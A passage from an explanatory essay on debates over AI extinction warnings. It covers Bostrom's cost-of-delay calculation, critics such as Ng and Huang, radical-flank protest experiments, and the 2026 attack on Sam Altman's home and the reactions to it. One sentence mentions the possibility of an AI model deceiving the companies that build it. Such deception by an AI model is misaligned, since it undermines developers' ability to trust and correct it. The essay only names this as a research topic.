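Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, later worried that the fear might go too far. He told the website UnHerd in 2023 that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He still thought that outcome was unlikely, but less so than before. His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die of something and a superintelligent AI might cure disease and ageing.

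A simplified version of the calculation shows what the argument depends on. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, and it would be worth the cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

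Safety researchers who put the risk at 10% or more might well hope to achieve that in a year. But a delay in which they learned nothing would not be worth it, so on this argument people who want a pause have a strong reason to protect safety research during it. The calculation counts only people alive now, so anyone who cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. In Bostrom's own models, which also leave out future generations, the best course was often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

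His fear of a permanent stop is less hypothetical now that members of Congress have proposed a permanent ban. But one country's ban would not stop AI everywhere, because developers could move abroad, as GM crop developers did.

### Critics who reject the warnings

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, does not share the fear of AI catastrophe. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. If he is right, the warnings lead to regulations that harm small developers, including academics who study open models.

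Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that the warnings make AI less safe. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he said that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", as Gizmodo reported. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot'* (2026) quotes his reason, that such talk was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". In an interview that spring, according to Ma (2026), he accepted that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help, but said their predictions would backfire.

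Fear can deter investment in this way, as it did with GM crops in Europe, but private funding and staff for AI safety research grew after the 2023 warnings. Huang also seems to have meant something different by safety, since he listed it alongside making AI more functional and productive. Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for that kind of safety, but not necessarily to study whether a model would deceive them. Huang also has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies buy. Gizmodo noted that his fortune had grown by nearly $100 billion during the AI boom.

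### Whether extreme groups help moderate ones

Sociologists call the most extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. These groups could help moderate groups by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on this with AI groups, so the evidence comes mostly from environmental and animal-rights campaigns.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, reported two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, participants read about an animal-rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. The group either marched peacefully, or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on the streets, with some members advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description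 of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used climate groups.

People who had first read about extreme tactics supported the moderate group more, by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. Extreme goals had no such effect. In the animal-rights experiment, extreme goals also reduced support for the radical group about twice as much as extreme tactics did. Yudkowsky and most people who agree with him have radical goals but peaceful tactics, so if the result holds for AI, their demands will not make a group like METR look more reasonable.

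Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design favoured a helpful effect, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily compare them. Outside an experiment, opponents can also deliberately associate moderates with radicals.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment, in which 8,001 French citizens responded to accounts of a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The extreme protests did not benefit moderate groups.

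Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about two campaigns. Reading about a violent faction increased support for the moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking it only reduced support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two studies in which extreme climate protests turned people against the activists involved but did not reduce support for the wider movement.

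A real campaign also provides some evidence. In 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund supports disruptive climate protest, so it had reason to publicise the result. Anyone in Britain could have heard about the blockade, so the survey had no comparison group, and something else in the news may have caused the rise.

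The most practical finding comes from *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. Moderate climate activists gained support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. AI safety groups had an opportunity to do the same in April 2026.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Federal officials said he was carrying kerosene and a document about killing Altman and humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

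The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay from the suspect's Substack that praised warriors who are willing to kill for their ideas. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis and called the case a "property crime, at best," according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

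This was the second alarm at OpenAI in five months. The first came in November 2025, when the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group in a dispute over nonviolence and was still missing in April. The lockdown had already made some safety advocates wary of a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the field had until then worked mostly behind the scenes.

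Some supporters of the industry blamed people who warn about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Altman at first linked the attack to a critical *New Yorker* profile that he called "incendiary", but later withdrew the word. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had first made the debate so heated, and Altman had himself warned that AI could have extreme outcomes.

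OpenAI staff disagreed in public. After Chris Lehane blamed irresponsible criticism, Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". He softened his objection after reading Lehane's remarks in full.

Moreno-Gama did have contact with the groups his accusers had in mind. He had posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and moderators had warned him about one of them. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI argued that peaceful campaigns give frightened people something to do, and that without them desperate individuals would act alone. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that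 he stopped posting when told it would. Fortune (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute also condemned the violence.

Safety advocates also argued about their own language. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, urged them to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He still thought it legitimate for people who believed that building superintelligence would kill everyone to say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect, not an accusation. Soares rejected the idea that such claims encourage violence, arguing that high stakes do not make a bad strategy good. According to The AI Daily Brief, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thought that activism by non-experts now added little, because experts were already discussing the risks, and that it could lead to violence.

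Moreno-Gama's writings suggest that fear of extinction probably influenced him, though his mental health may have mattered as much. People have also turned to violence over AI for other reasons. Three days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". A research group at Princeton had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Milder warnings about extinction would probably not have prevented these incidents.

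Nobody seems to have measured whether the attack reduced trust in safety groups or support for their research. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that violence by radicals can make moderates more credible, and the groups' quick condemnations fit the approach that worked in Austria. Krishnan's reaction deliberately linked moderates to radicals, which could cancel that benefit. PauseAI was short of money by mid-2026, but it had raised less than $600,000 since 2023, so its difficulties began well before the attack. Safety researchers kept their influence in Congress, and within six months METR's president testified before the Senate at a Republican's invitation.
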